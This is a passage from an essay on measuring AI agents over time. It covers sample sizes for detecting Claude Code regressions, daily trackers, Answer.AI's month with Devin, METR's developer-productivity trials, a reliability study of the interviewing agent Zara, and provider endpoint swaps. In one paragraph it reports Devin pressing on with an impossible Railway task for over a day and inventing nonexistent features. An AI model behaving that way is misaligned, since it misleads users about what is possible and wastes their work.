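Comparing the two versions takes about 5,600 trials in total. Using a different task for each trial would require more than eleven times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains. Detecting a fall of 10 points would take only about 250 trials of each version, because the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of d.

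Pairing reduces the work. If both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. The formula becomes

n = 7.84 × (s − d²) ÷ d²

where s is the share of tasks with different results. For unrelated tasks at an 80% success rate, s would be about 0.32. In the Qwen Code experiment, two attempts at the same task with the same release had different results 12.3% of the time. If that share applied here, about 1,060 pairs would be enough, or 38% of the original number. An evaluator who only wanted to know about the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could get there by running each task a little over twice with each version.

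Anthropic's "3% drop" could mean either three percentage points or 3% of the original score. The report doesn't specify which, and it doesn't identify the evaluation or give the starting score or number of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* both repeat the figure without clarifying it. From a starting score of 80%, a relative fall of 3% would be 2.4 points, and detecting it would take about 4,400 independent trials of each version, compared with 2,800 for a three-point fall. The drop was also the worst result Anthropic mentioned from a set of evaluations, so chance is more likely to have exaggerated it. However, pure chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared with two models.

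Users could not have noticed a three-point fall by counting successes. At ten tasks a day, a user would have given the agent 40 tasks in the four days that the length limits were active, so the fall would have meant about one extra failure. But users also see how the agent works, and a programmer who watches it propose an idea it rejected ten minutes earlier can recognise a fault from one session. This is probably why users noticed the clearing bug before it showed up in any benchmark. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

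### Daily trackers

Some outsiders test coding agents every day to catch this kind of decline. MarginLab, which says it has no connection to the model providers, runs the best documented tracker. It started the tracker after an earlier group of faults at Anthropic. Willison recorded one from August 2025, when a bad update to the software that runs the models made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours.

MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. According to MarginLab's description in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, it always uses the newest release of the ordinary command-line program with the best model. The tracker can therefore show what a user with an up-to-date copy gets, but not whether a change came from the model, the harness or Anthropic's servers, because all three can change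 at once.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in the success rate that MarginLab requires before it calls a result significant.

| Period | Attempts | Change required, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 |
| 28 days | 1,400 | 2.3 |

MarginLab would flag a real drop exactly as large as the required change only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured drop smaller as larger. Using monthly figures, it would detect a lasting three-point drop roughly 70% of the time if it knew the earlier success rate exactly. The length limits lasted only four days, or 200 attempts. Over that period the required change would be about 7 points, so the tracker would almost certainly have missed a three-point drop. It would also have missed the clearing bug, however severe, unless a task sat idle for an hour.

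The lower default effort setting lasted 34 days, long enough for MarginLab to make about 1,700 attempts. With that many, MarginLab could have detected a moderate effect from the change if it left the setting at its default.

A significant result would still need an explanation. According to a discussion copied on frontpage, the tracker showed in late January a fall of about 4% over the previous month, more than a month before Anthropic lowered the default effort. One of SWE-bench's creators replied that 50 tasks once a day were too few, and that even busy servers could affect the score. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Ten runs would produce 3,000 attempts a day, enough to detect a three-point fall within a day or two, but would take sixty times the work.

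In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown describes another tracker, which uses SWE-Bench-Pro. Claude Code's typical success rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7, while three versions of Codex stayed between 54% and 58%. Brown attributes the increase to a better model. But by 23 April, Claude Code's default effort for Opus 4.7 was "xhigh", higher than the default for Opus 4.6. If his tracker used the defaults, the higher effort setting may explain some of the 11-point increase.

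Brown also reports a later fall to about 52%, which he calls significant. His article doesn't give the number of tasks per day. He sells access to competing models, so he benefits if readers worry about relying on one provider. With a 5% threshold, a tracker that checks every day will raise about five false alarms in 95 days even if nothing changes.

### What Anthropic promised and what it did

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. If a change might make the agent less capable, Anthropic would test it for longer and release it gradually. It also promised to provide a better code review tool for staff and customers, and to explain product decisions more fully on X and GitHub.

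Some of this was already in place when the report appeared. Anthropic had opened the account on X, built software for reviewing changes to the instructions, and told its developers to limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits that day.

By December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have published results from the new evaluations, the length of any trial period or the share of staff using the public build. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the remaining measures, which are the ones most likely to prevent another such episode.

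The release notes contain a little evidence about how Anthropic discloses changes. In one entry from the autumn, Anthropic explains that Claude Code will move users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to Anthropic's alias `fable`, and gives the command for switching back. The change applies immediately on individual plans, but only with the organisation's permission on business plans. Users can therefore find out about the change and reverse it, but the entry doesn't show that Anthropic tested it first.

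InfoQ reports a Reddit user's complaint that Anthropic had not fully removed the length limits: instructions to be brief were still there after 20 April, he said, and the agent worked better with a script to counteract them. The phrase he quoted, "short and concise", is not in the line that Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. InfoQ treats the improvement as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script also made the agent reread its sources, which could have improved its work with or without the instructions to be brief.

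## Two published verdicts on coding agents and what later tests found

People often keep quoting a test of an agent long after the agent has changed. In January 2025 the research lab Answer.AI reported that the coding agent Devin had succeeded at three of 20 tasks. Six months later METR reported that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI. Both figures match the original sources, and people were still quoting them after the tools had changed. METR ran a second experiment, but nobody appears to have repeated Answer.AI's test.

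### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Devin is a hosted agent made by Cognition. Users send it a task through Slack, and it works on its own cloud computer with a browser, a code editor and a shell. Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists every task the team gave it.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
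| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, built a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, and researched how to make a Discord bot. But it got stuck reading web pages when asked to collect a researcher's latest papers, and it produced a colour theme that looked right but had no effect. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

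One of the inconclusive tasks was impossible because the team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't support. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. A better agent would have quickly reported that the task couldn't be done.

A stricter marker might have reported two successes, because the Discord research counted as a success although some of its code was wrong. With only 20 tasks, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 5% to 36%, even if the tasks had been chosen at random from the team's work. They were not, and three of the five changes to existing projects involved nbdev, a specialised tool for writing software in notebooks. A company with more conventional code might have had better results.

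An engineer at Liquid AI got a similar result at about the same time. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes ten tasks, costing $212 in total, of which Devin completed one fully and one partly. Answer.AI's verdict was therefore probably fair to the version of Devin available that winter.

### What Cognition changed afterwards

Cognition announced a relevant update eight days after Answer.AI's post. The table matches problems from the trial with later changes described in Cognition's 2025 and 2026 release notes and in its *Introducing Devin 2.2* (2026).

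| Problem in the trial | Later change, according to Cognition |
|---|---|
| Ignored a project's conventions and added a package it didn't need | 16 January 2025: more likely to find the relevant files and reuse existing code |
| Got stuck trying to fix errors | 26 February 2025: less likely to loop when automatic checks fail |
| Made web pages and themes that didn't work | 26 February 2025: better at testing changes to an interface; 24 February 2026: can test its work by operating a computer |
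| Wrote overcomplicated code before anyone could redirect it | 25 March 2025: shows an initial plan, and users can edit its work as it goes |
| Pressed on with tasks it couldn't do | 15 May 2025: rates its own confidence and waits for approval unless the rating is high |
| Raised false alarms in a security review | By November 2026: security findings can carry the result of a check in a sandbox |

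Cognition also changed the model, adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and offering a new agent built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. By 19 December it had moved all enterprise customers to the newest version and removed the old agent from their menu, so customers could no longer run the two side by side.

These notes show that Cognition worked on the same kinds of problem, but they don't show that it solved them. Cognition wrote that Devin's confidence ratings were "highly correlated with success" but gave no figures. Some failures are hard to match to any update. For example, when Answer.AI asked Devin why a login key wasn't working in a setup script, Devin never looked for the fault outside the script.

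The closest thing to a later test is *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, written in April 2025 by the same Liquid AI engineer, tuliren, who reported keeping the subscription after learning to expect Devin to do 30–50% of the work. That figure is the share of each job Devin does, so it can't be compared with the earlier one in ten, which is the share of jobs it completed. tuliren credits practice for the change of mind, but Cognition had released several large updates in the meantime, and either could explain it.

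We therefore don't know whether the old verdict still holds for Devin in late 2026. I would be surprised if Devin still failed 14 of the 20 tasks after nearly two years of new models and features, but nobody seems to have checked. An exact repeat may no longer be possible, because Answer.AI left out at least one of its prompts and some of the projects may now contain the feature that Devin failed to add.

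### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR measured how long people took, rather than whether an agent succeeded alone. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code.

The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer worked under both conditions, so the comparison didn't depend on one group being more skilled than the other.

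METR defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A positive value means AI made the work slower. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The estimate was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At +19%, a task that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and METR corrected for this using the developers' advance estimates.

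Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR found evidence in surveys, interviews and screen recordings for five factors that may explain the result: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR calls its analysis of the factors speculative because the trial was too small to test them separately. It also warns that better models or a better harness could produce a speed-up in the same setting.

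### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
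| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both new estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. Still, if these are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the shift from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the first figure covers all 16 developers, and the ten who returned may have differed from the six who didn't.

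A more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

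Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, four of them take 20 minutes and the other six still take an hour, so AI cuts the total time by 27%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the saving on the remaining seven is only about 10%. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair for those seven tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

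METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true speed-up. That is plausible, because the people and tasks missing from the data are mostly those with the most to gain from AI. But errors in recording time could bias the estimates in either direction, and some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

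### Why platform updates can't take all the credit

At least five things differed between the two experiments.

| | First trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer models |
| Harness and tools | Mostly Cursor Pro | More use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Users' skill | 44% had used Cursor before | Developers had had longer to practise |
| Participants | 16 developers at $150 an hour | 10 of them and 47 others, at $50 an hour |
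| Tasks | Large, mature projects | New developers' projects included smaller and newer ones, and many developers held tasks back |

Random assignment within each experiment isolated the effect of allowing AI at that time. The differences between the two experiments were not randomised, so the change from +19% to −18% could reflect better models, better harnesses, more practice, or a different mix of people and tasks.

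Looking only at the returning developers removes some of the differences between people, but not the effect of the practice they had gained. That practice may not matter much, since developers in the first trial who already knew Cursor were slowed by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In his 2025 talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker still treated skill as an open question and suggested that Cursor may not have made full use of its models' abilities.

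METR's separate comparison of harnesses found no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because those agents worked without a person. To isolate the effect of updates, an experimenter would have to randomly assign the same developers to the old tools, the new tools or no AI during the same months. That would require access to the old versions. Testing the old model with the new harness would also separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

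### Quoted after the tools had changed

According to Becker's talk, the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. When the paper came out in July, the result was already about four months old. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", 2026) presented the result as news on 24 July 2026. By then most of the tasks were about 16 months old, and METR's follow-up had been public for five months.

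Sina's summary lists the tools as Cursor Pro and Claude, without a version, so a reader in July 2026 would naturally think of the products then on sale. The headline's arithmetic is also wrong, because a developer whose tasks each take 19% longer completes about 16% less work per hour.

Answer.AI's result went out of date sooner. Conffab's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), an entry on a link-collecting site, recommended Answer.AI's post on 24 February, the day Cognition put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into Devin. Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, summarized three successes in 20 tasks by saying that Devin "is astonishingly bad at its job". The present tense makes one month's results sound like a lasting property of the product.

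A newer result doesn't always correct an older one, because people can misread the newer one too. METR described the returning developers' result as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that they took 18% less time. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, list the first trial as −19% and the follow-up as −18%, and conclude that the estimate was "essentially unchanged". It had moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% more time to 18% less.

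Others made the opposite mistake and claimed that the follow-up had shown an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects them, rightly pointing out that METR considered the data unreliable. But he goes too far when he writes that developers "won't work without" AI, since METR thought this problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

### Which findings survive a change of tool

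Old results are still useful as dated records. Without the first trial, for example, nobody could tell that the returning developers' result had changed direction. An old test can also show how people and tools interact, and some of those findings depend less on the tool's version.

The best candidate is the finding that developers misjudged their own speed. They thought AI made them 20% faster, but it made them 19% slower, a gap of 39 points. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, where AI slowed them by 2%, the gap would be 22 points. METR (2025) considered this gap better supported than the slowdown and more likely to apply elsewhere.

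Developers' feeling that AI makes them faster is still poor evidence that it does. But the size of the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed does not carry over to newer tools, and if those tools really do save time, developers may now be right that AI speeds them up. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work that March, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap.

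The finding about familiarity should also last for some time, because it concerns the person as much as the tool. Someone who already knows the solution may type it faster than they can explain it. Michels and colleagues propose more broadly that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows people down, on mature projects. The follow-up gives little support to this idea. The new developers' projects included smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap too much, and the selection problems are too serious, for this to count as evidence against the idea.

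Checking the AI's work still takes time with newer tools, though the checking is often done by someone other than the person using them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully translate into more finished software. The details from 2025, such as developers accepting fewer than 44% of suggestions, describe the tools used then.

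Less of Answer.AI's trial still holds up. Its list of failures is a good source of test cases for a new agent. Its advice to prefer tools that let the developer stay in control, such as Cursor, has weaker support because it rested mostly on the team's impressions, with few timings. A few months later, developers in METR's study, most of them using Cursor, mistakenly thought it was saving them time.

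## An interviewing agent measured for six months: how long an evaluation lasts

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) estimates that an evaluation of Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video, stays informative for about five weeks. Zara conducts these interviews for micro1, a company with its own hiring platform. The estimate is based on reviewers' scores for 2,611 of Zara's interviews, which they assessed in 14 batches between 29 March and 24 August 2026. Nobody measured Devin or METR's developers often enough to show how quickly those results went out of date.

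The working paper is a preliminary first version, dated 4 October 2026, and its authors have ties to the company. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*. He and Zhang also wrote an earlier paper with micro1's founder, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which describes human evaluation as a lasting need of the AI industry. They therefore have reasons to find that Zara is improving and that regular human evaluation is worth paying for. But they also report results the company would be unlikely to advertise, including an update that coincided with more serious failures.

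### What the reviewers scored

micro1's *Zara* (2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could interview people for any skill and send feedback to rejected applicants. For the 2026 study, reviewers watched recordings of interviews and filled in a checklist with nine categories, such as delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. The study's reliability index is the average share of checks passed across the nine. The checklist is mostly technical, so a high score means roughly that the call worked, not that Zara judged the applicant well. Reviewers also flagged critical failures and gave an overall impression out of ten.

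On average, Zara passed about 97% of the checks. The study reports changes in the index in standard deviations (SD) of individual recordings' scores.

The company's engineers put new versions of Zara into production on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zara used outside vendors' models under fixed version names, so the launch of a newer model should not have affected it. Around one such launch, on 23 April, the index rose by only 0.02 SD, compared with 0.20 SD around the 12 April update. A vendor could still have changed the model behind a fixed name at some other time. The 12 April update also included a new "realtime alias", so part of Zara may not have used a fixed version.

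### A strict reviewer hid the improvement

Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 SD lower on the index than A did. As B took on more of the work, this difference lowered Zara's average score regardless of how Zara performed.

On 9 May, B had not yet started. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 interviews, or 43%. The effect on the average was

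share scored by B × difference between B and A = 0.43 × (−0.79) = −0.34

The uncorrected average rose by only 0.13 SD between those dates, but Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.48 after removing the effect of the reviewers. Over the longer period from 29 March to 10 August, the corrected index rose by 0.53, while the uncorrected averages showed almost no trend. A manager who looked only at the averages would have seen almost no improvement from five months of engineering.

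The correction treats each score as the sum of Zara's reliability in that batch, the reviewer's severity and random noise. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, the difference between their scores can't come from a change in Zara over time. It could still come from the interviews if one reviewer tended to get harder ones. If B had replaced A with no overlap, nobody could have told whether a drop in scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

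Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, rise by 0.124 SD a month, slightly faster than the 0.102 for both reviewers after correction. This is good evidence that the correction did not create the trend. But both reviewers may have become more lenient over the summer, which would look the same as a better agent. The company could test this by having them rescore old recordings without knowing the dates.

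B was stricter than A only on some measures. The difference was 1.40 SD for delays, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A. That difference shrank from about seven percentage points in late May to almost nothing from mid-July, so a single fixed correction works better for the index than for critical failures.

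The structure of the conversation improved most clearly. The share of interviews with a structural problem fell from 63% to 23%, and this was the only one of the nine categories whose trend remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing. The reviewers' overall impression did not clearly improve.

Support tickets provide some independent evidence. The number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but their ratio to tickets about technical issues fell by about 10% a month, and their ratio to the estimated number of interviews fell by about 7% a month. New applicants may have been more or less willing to complain than earlier ones, so the tickets are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

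### A new automated judge is a new reviewer

When a language model acts as the judge, replacing it with a new version can hide an improvement in the same way as hiring a stricter reviewer. Suppose an agent improves from 60% to 66% by the old judge's standards, but the new judge rejects one in eleven of the answers that the old one would have accepted. The reported score is then

66% × 10/11 = 60%

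and the agent appears not to have changed. A more lenient judge could just as easily create an improvement that never happened. If the evaluator reaches the judge through an alias, the switch can happen without anyone at the evaluator's end choosing it.

The evaluator can measure the difference by having both versions of the judge mark the same stored answers. This is easier than with people, because software can quickly re-mark thousands of old answers. But the evaluator must have kept the answers, and the provider must still offer the old judge. The evaluator should also compare the marks on each criterion separately, since a new judge, like reviewer B, may be stricter on one criterion and more lenient on another.

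An automated judge can rate the same answer differently each time, even when the judge is kept fixed. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that studies often check whether a judge's ratings match people's but not whether they stay the same when the judge rates an answer again. An evaluator who reruns only the new judge could mistake this ordinary variation for a difference between versions.

Zhang and Esposito write that "a judge version is a rater," though their data come only from human reviewers. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap they found, and the gap between two versions of a model could be much larger or smaller.

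### How uncertainty grows after an evaluation

After removing the reviewers' effect, Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly the index moved. In their model, an agent's reliability changes when engineers make repairs, which the company knows about. Reliability also moves up or down by a random amount each week for reasons that don't appear in the company's records.

An evaluation reduces the company's uncertainty about the agent but doesn't eliminate it, because reviewers see only a sample of interviews. Uncertainty then grows until the next evaluation. If nobody deliberately changes the agent in the meantime,

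uncertainty after s weeks = P0 + q × s

Uncertainty is measured here as a variance, the square of a standard deviation. P0 is the uncertainty left right after the evaluation, q is the uncertainty that unrecorded changes add each week, and s is the number of weeks since the evaluation.

Let D be the size of a change that the company would want to know about. The model treats the old result as no longer informative about such a change once the typical error has grown to D, which happens when the uncertainty reaches D². Solving for s gives

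s = (D² − P0) ÷ q

The typical unrecorded movement in one week was 0.086 SD, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The study's forecasts imply that P0 is about 0.003, a typical error of about 0.055 SD just after an evaluation. For D, Zhang and Esposito used the change of 0.20 SD around the April update, the largest around any of the three. The horizon is therefore

(0.20² − 0.003) ÷ 0.0074 = 5.0 weeks

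If q doubled to 0.0148, the horizon would halve to 2.5 weeks. Doubling the typical weekly movement would quadruple q, because q is the square of that movement, and would reduce the horizon to about nine days.

| Case | Typical weekly movement | D | Horizon in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's estimate | 0.086 | 0.20 | 5 |
| q doubled | 0.122 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Lowest movement in the 95% interval | 0.041 | 0.20 | 21 |
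| Highest movement in the 95% interval | 0.180 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Half the size of change | 0.086 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Twice the size of change | 0.086 | 0.40 | 21 |

An engineer who needs to know about small changes therefore has to test far more often than a manager who only worries about large ones. The manager can still use an evaluation after it is out of date for the engineer.

The model's threshold is also lenient. At five weeks, there is about a one in three chance that Zara's true reliability differs from the last estimate by at least 0.20 SD. To keep this chance at 5%, the company would have to evaluate Zara again after about one week.

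### How often to evaluate

More frequent evaluations cost more, but they leave the company relying on old results for less time. If c is the cost of one evaluation, h is the number of weeks between evaluations and k is the weekly loss from one unit of uncertainty, the average weekly cost is

c ÷ h + k × (P0 + qh ÷ 2)

The last term contains qh ÷ 2 because unrecorded change adds nothing at the start of the interval and qh by the end. If P0 barely depends on h, the cost is lowest when

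h = √(2c ÷ (kq))

An evaluation that costs four times as much should take place half as often. If q doubled, the horizon would halve, but the best interval between evaluations would shrink by only 29%, from 14 days to about 10.

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate the best interval for Zara because they don't know c or k. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month over six months, or roughly $3,300 per batch, though the reviewers also scored test versions of the agent. At that price, two weeks would be the best interval if an error of 0.20 SD in the company's estimate cost it about $9,000 a week. If the error cost a quarter as much, the best interval would be four weeks.

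The rule assumes that losses grow with the square of the error and that each evaluation is precise compared with the change between evaluations. It also assumes that engineers can act on every result immediately, which fits Zara badly because reviewers produced findings about every two weeks but engineers updated the production version only three times.

Limited repair time can make an evaluation worth more or less. Suppose one of two equally likely faults is costing a company 10 units, and nobody knows which. Each repair costs 1. If the engineers have time for both repairs, they can gain 8 without an evaluation by making both. Knowing which fault is real would raise this to 9, so the evaluation is worth 1. If they have time for only one repair, they can expect to gain 4 if they guess which fault is real, or 9 if they know, so the evaluation is worth 5. If they have no time for either repair,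 they can't act on the result, so the evaluation is worth nothing.

### How much rests on one step in May

The five-week estimate comes mostly from a jump in the index in late May. The estimated weekly movement hardly changed when Zhang and Esposito allowed the index to jump freely at the three production updates, but it fell to zero when they also allowed a jump in late May. The index seems to have moved in a few steps, in April, late May and late July, rather than a little every week. With only 14 batches, however, the data can't rule out steady drift. Even with the May step removed, the interval for typical weekly movement extends up to 0.151 SD.

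The largest step, about 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last production update. Nothing in the company's change log explains it. An engineer may have changed a setting or prompt stored outside the main code, a vendor may have updated a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The April update may also have taken several weeks to show its full effect.

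Part of the step could come from the reviewer correction. In the batch of 1 June, one of B's first, B's scores averaged only 0.53 SD below A's. The correction uses a constant gap of 0.79 SD, so it raises B's scores 0.26 SD too much relative to A's. B scored about half the batch, so the batch's corrected average is about 0.13 SD higher than it would be from A's scores alone. The gap in a single batch is uncertain, so some of this may be chance, but a sizeable part of the step that determines the horizon may reflect a new reviewer settling into the job.

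The applicants also changed. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Colleagues' referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings don't identify the job or applicant, so nobody can compare Zara's performance on the same kinds of interview over time. An anchor run, a repeat test of an unchanged reference agent, would have helped to show whether Zara had improved or the interviews had become easier.

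A change in applicants is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the categories that improved were mostly ones the engineers had worked on. Zara may not have caused some of the recorded problems. If an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a fault could make a second recording overwrite the first, and a reviewer might then blame Zara for bad synchronisation between sound and picture. Synchronisation problems accounted for 73% of critical failures.

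The 0.20 used for D is uncertain too. Its published standard error is 0.07, which is too small according to the study. Using 0.13 would give a horizon of about two weeks, and using 0.27 would give about nine. The study's range of one to 21 weeks covers only the uncertainty about how fast the index moves.

An easy checklist can also make an agent look more stable than it is. In five of the nine categories, more than 95% of recordings already had a perfect score, so scores there had almost no room to rise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem for public benchmarks, which distinguish models best when their tasks are close to the limit of what those models can do. Once nearly every recording passes, the estimated q may fall and the calculated horizon may lengthen, even if the agent is still changing in ways the checklist doesn't measure.

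This happened on a test version of Zara. Its overall impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten between spring and early summer, while the checklist index barely changed. The checklist did not cover whatever the reviewer disliked, so an evaluator who used only the index would have called the agent stable during its worst weeks.

This evidence comes from one agent at one company. A company that pins every component might see much less unrecorded change, and one that uses an alias might see more. The method is more useful to other companies than the five-week figure, because a company with its own repeated scores can calculate its own q.

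### When a platform adds a tool at one stroke

The drift model assumes that many small changes accumulate, but a platform that gives an agent code execution makes one large change on one day. Estimating q from a series that contains such a jump spreads the jump across all the weeks, including weeks when nothing happened.

For example, an agent that moves by 0.40 SD at random times, about once every 22 weeks, and otherwise stays the same has an average q of about 0.0073 (0.40² ÷ 22), almost the same as Zara's estimate. The table compares this agent with one that drifts gradually at Zara's estimated rate, ignoring the small uncertainty left by the evaluation.

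| Weeks since the evaluation | Gradual drift: chance of having moved by at least 0.20 SD | Jumps: chance of at least one jump of 0.40 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% |
| 12 | 50% | 42% |

If an agent drifts gradually, an evaluation result is almost certainly usable after a week and much less reliable after three months. If the agent changes in jumps, the result stays as reliable as when it was measured until the next jump, then is immediately badly wrong, however recent the evaluation was, so no single expiry date works.

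The date of a real platform update is often public, which makes a calendar rule even harder to defend. Suppose an evaluator tested a Snowflake agent on 19 August 2026, and the agent's owner added the new code tool the next day. A five-week rule would have kept the result in use until 23 September, although the agent could run Python from 20 August. If the owner had changed nothing, the same rule could have forced an unnecessary retest. The result should therefore expire when someone adds the tool to that agent. Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 also began on particular dates, namely the lower default effort, the clearing bug and the length limits.

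The drift model can also miss a new kind of ability. It describes movement up or down one scale, but the old tasks may not require the new ability. The index could then stay the same even though the agent can now install software or publish files. After such an update, the evaluator needs new tasks as well as a new score on the old ones.

An expired result may still be correct. The index did not change around Zara's update of 16 July, so a retest would only have confirmed the old score. The evaluator may reasonably keep the old result for tasks that clearly can't involve the part that was updated.

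A rule that results expire only at known events would have failed for Zara in late May, when the index moved without an entry in the change log. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend an evaluation after every deliberate update, and they use unrecorded movement to judge how long results last between updates. They suggest that Zara's fortnightly evaluations could still catch a change as large as the April one, because the forecast error over two weeks is about half that size. By their own estimates, the error is closer to two thirds of that size (0.13 SD against 0.20 SD), so the margin is smaller than they suggest.

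## How evaluators keep results comparable when the platform moves

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had nine models make 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks and recorded the problems that arose. One of the models was DeepSeek's R1, which the hosting company Together AI offered to developers. On the day DeepSeek released a newer version, R1-0528, Together AI began serving it under the old endpoint name, the name developers put in their requests. The paper warns that test results from before and after the switch can't be compared, although both appear to cover the same model.

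A change to OpenAI's API caused a more visible problem. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many harnesses relied on. Developers had to change their code before they could test the new models, and the repaired harnesses differed slightly from the ones that had produced the earlier scores. The endpoint swap was harder to notice because it broke nothing, and an evaluator who missed it would have published a plausible score for the wrong model.

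Some changes can happen within a single test. By default, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could send one request to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to an 8-bit copy. Storing a model at lower precision saves memory but can change its answers.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

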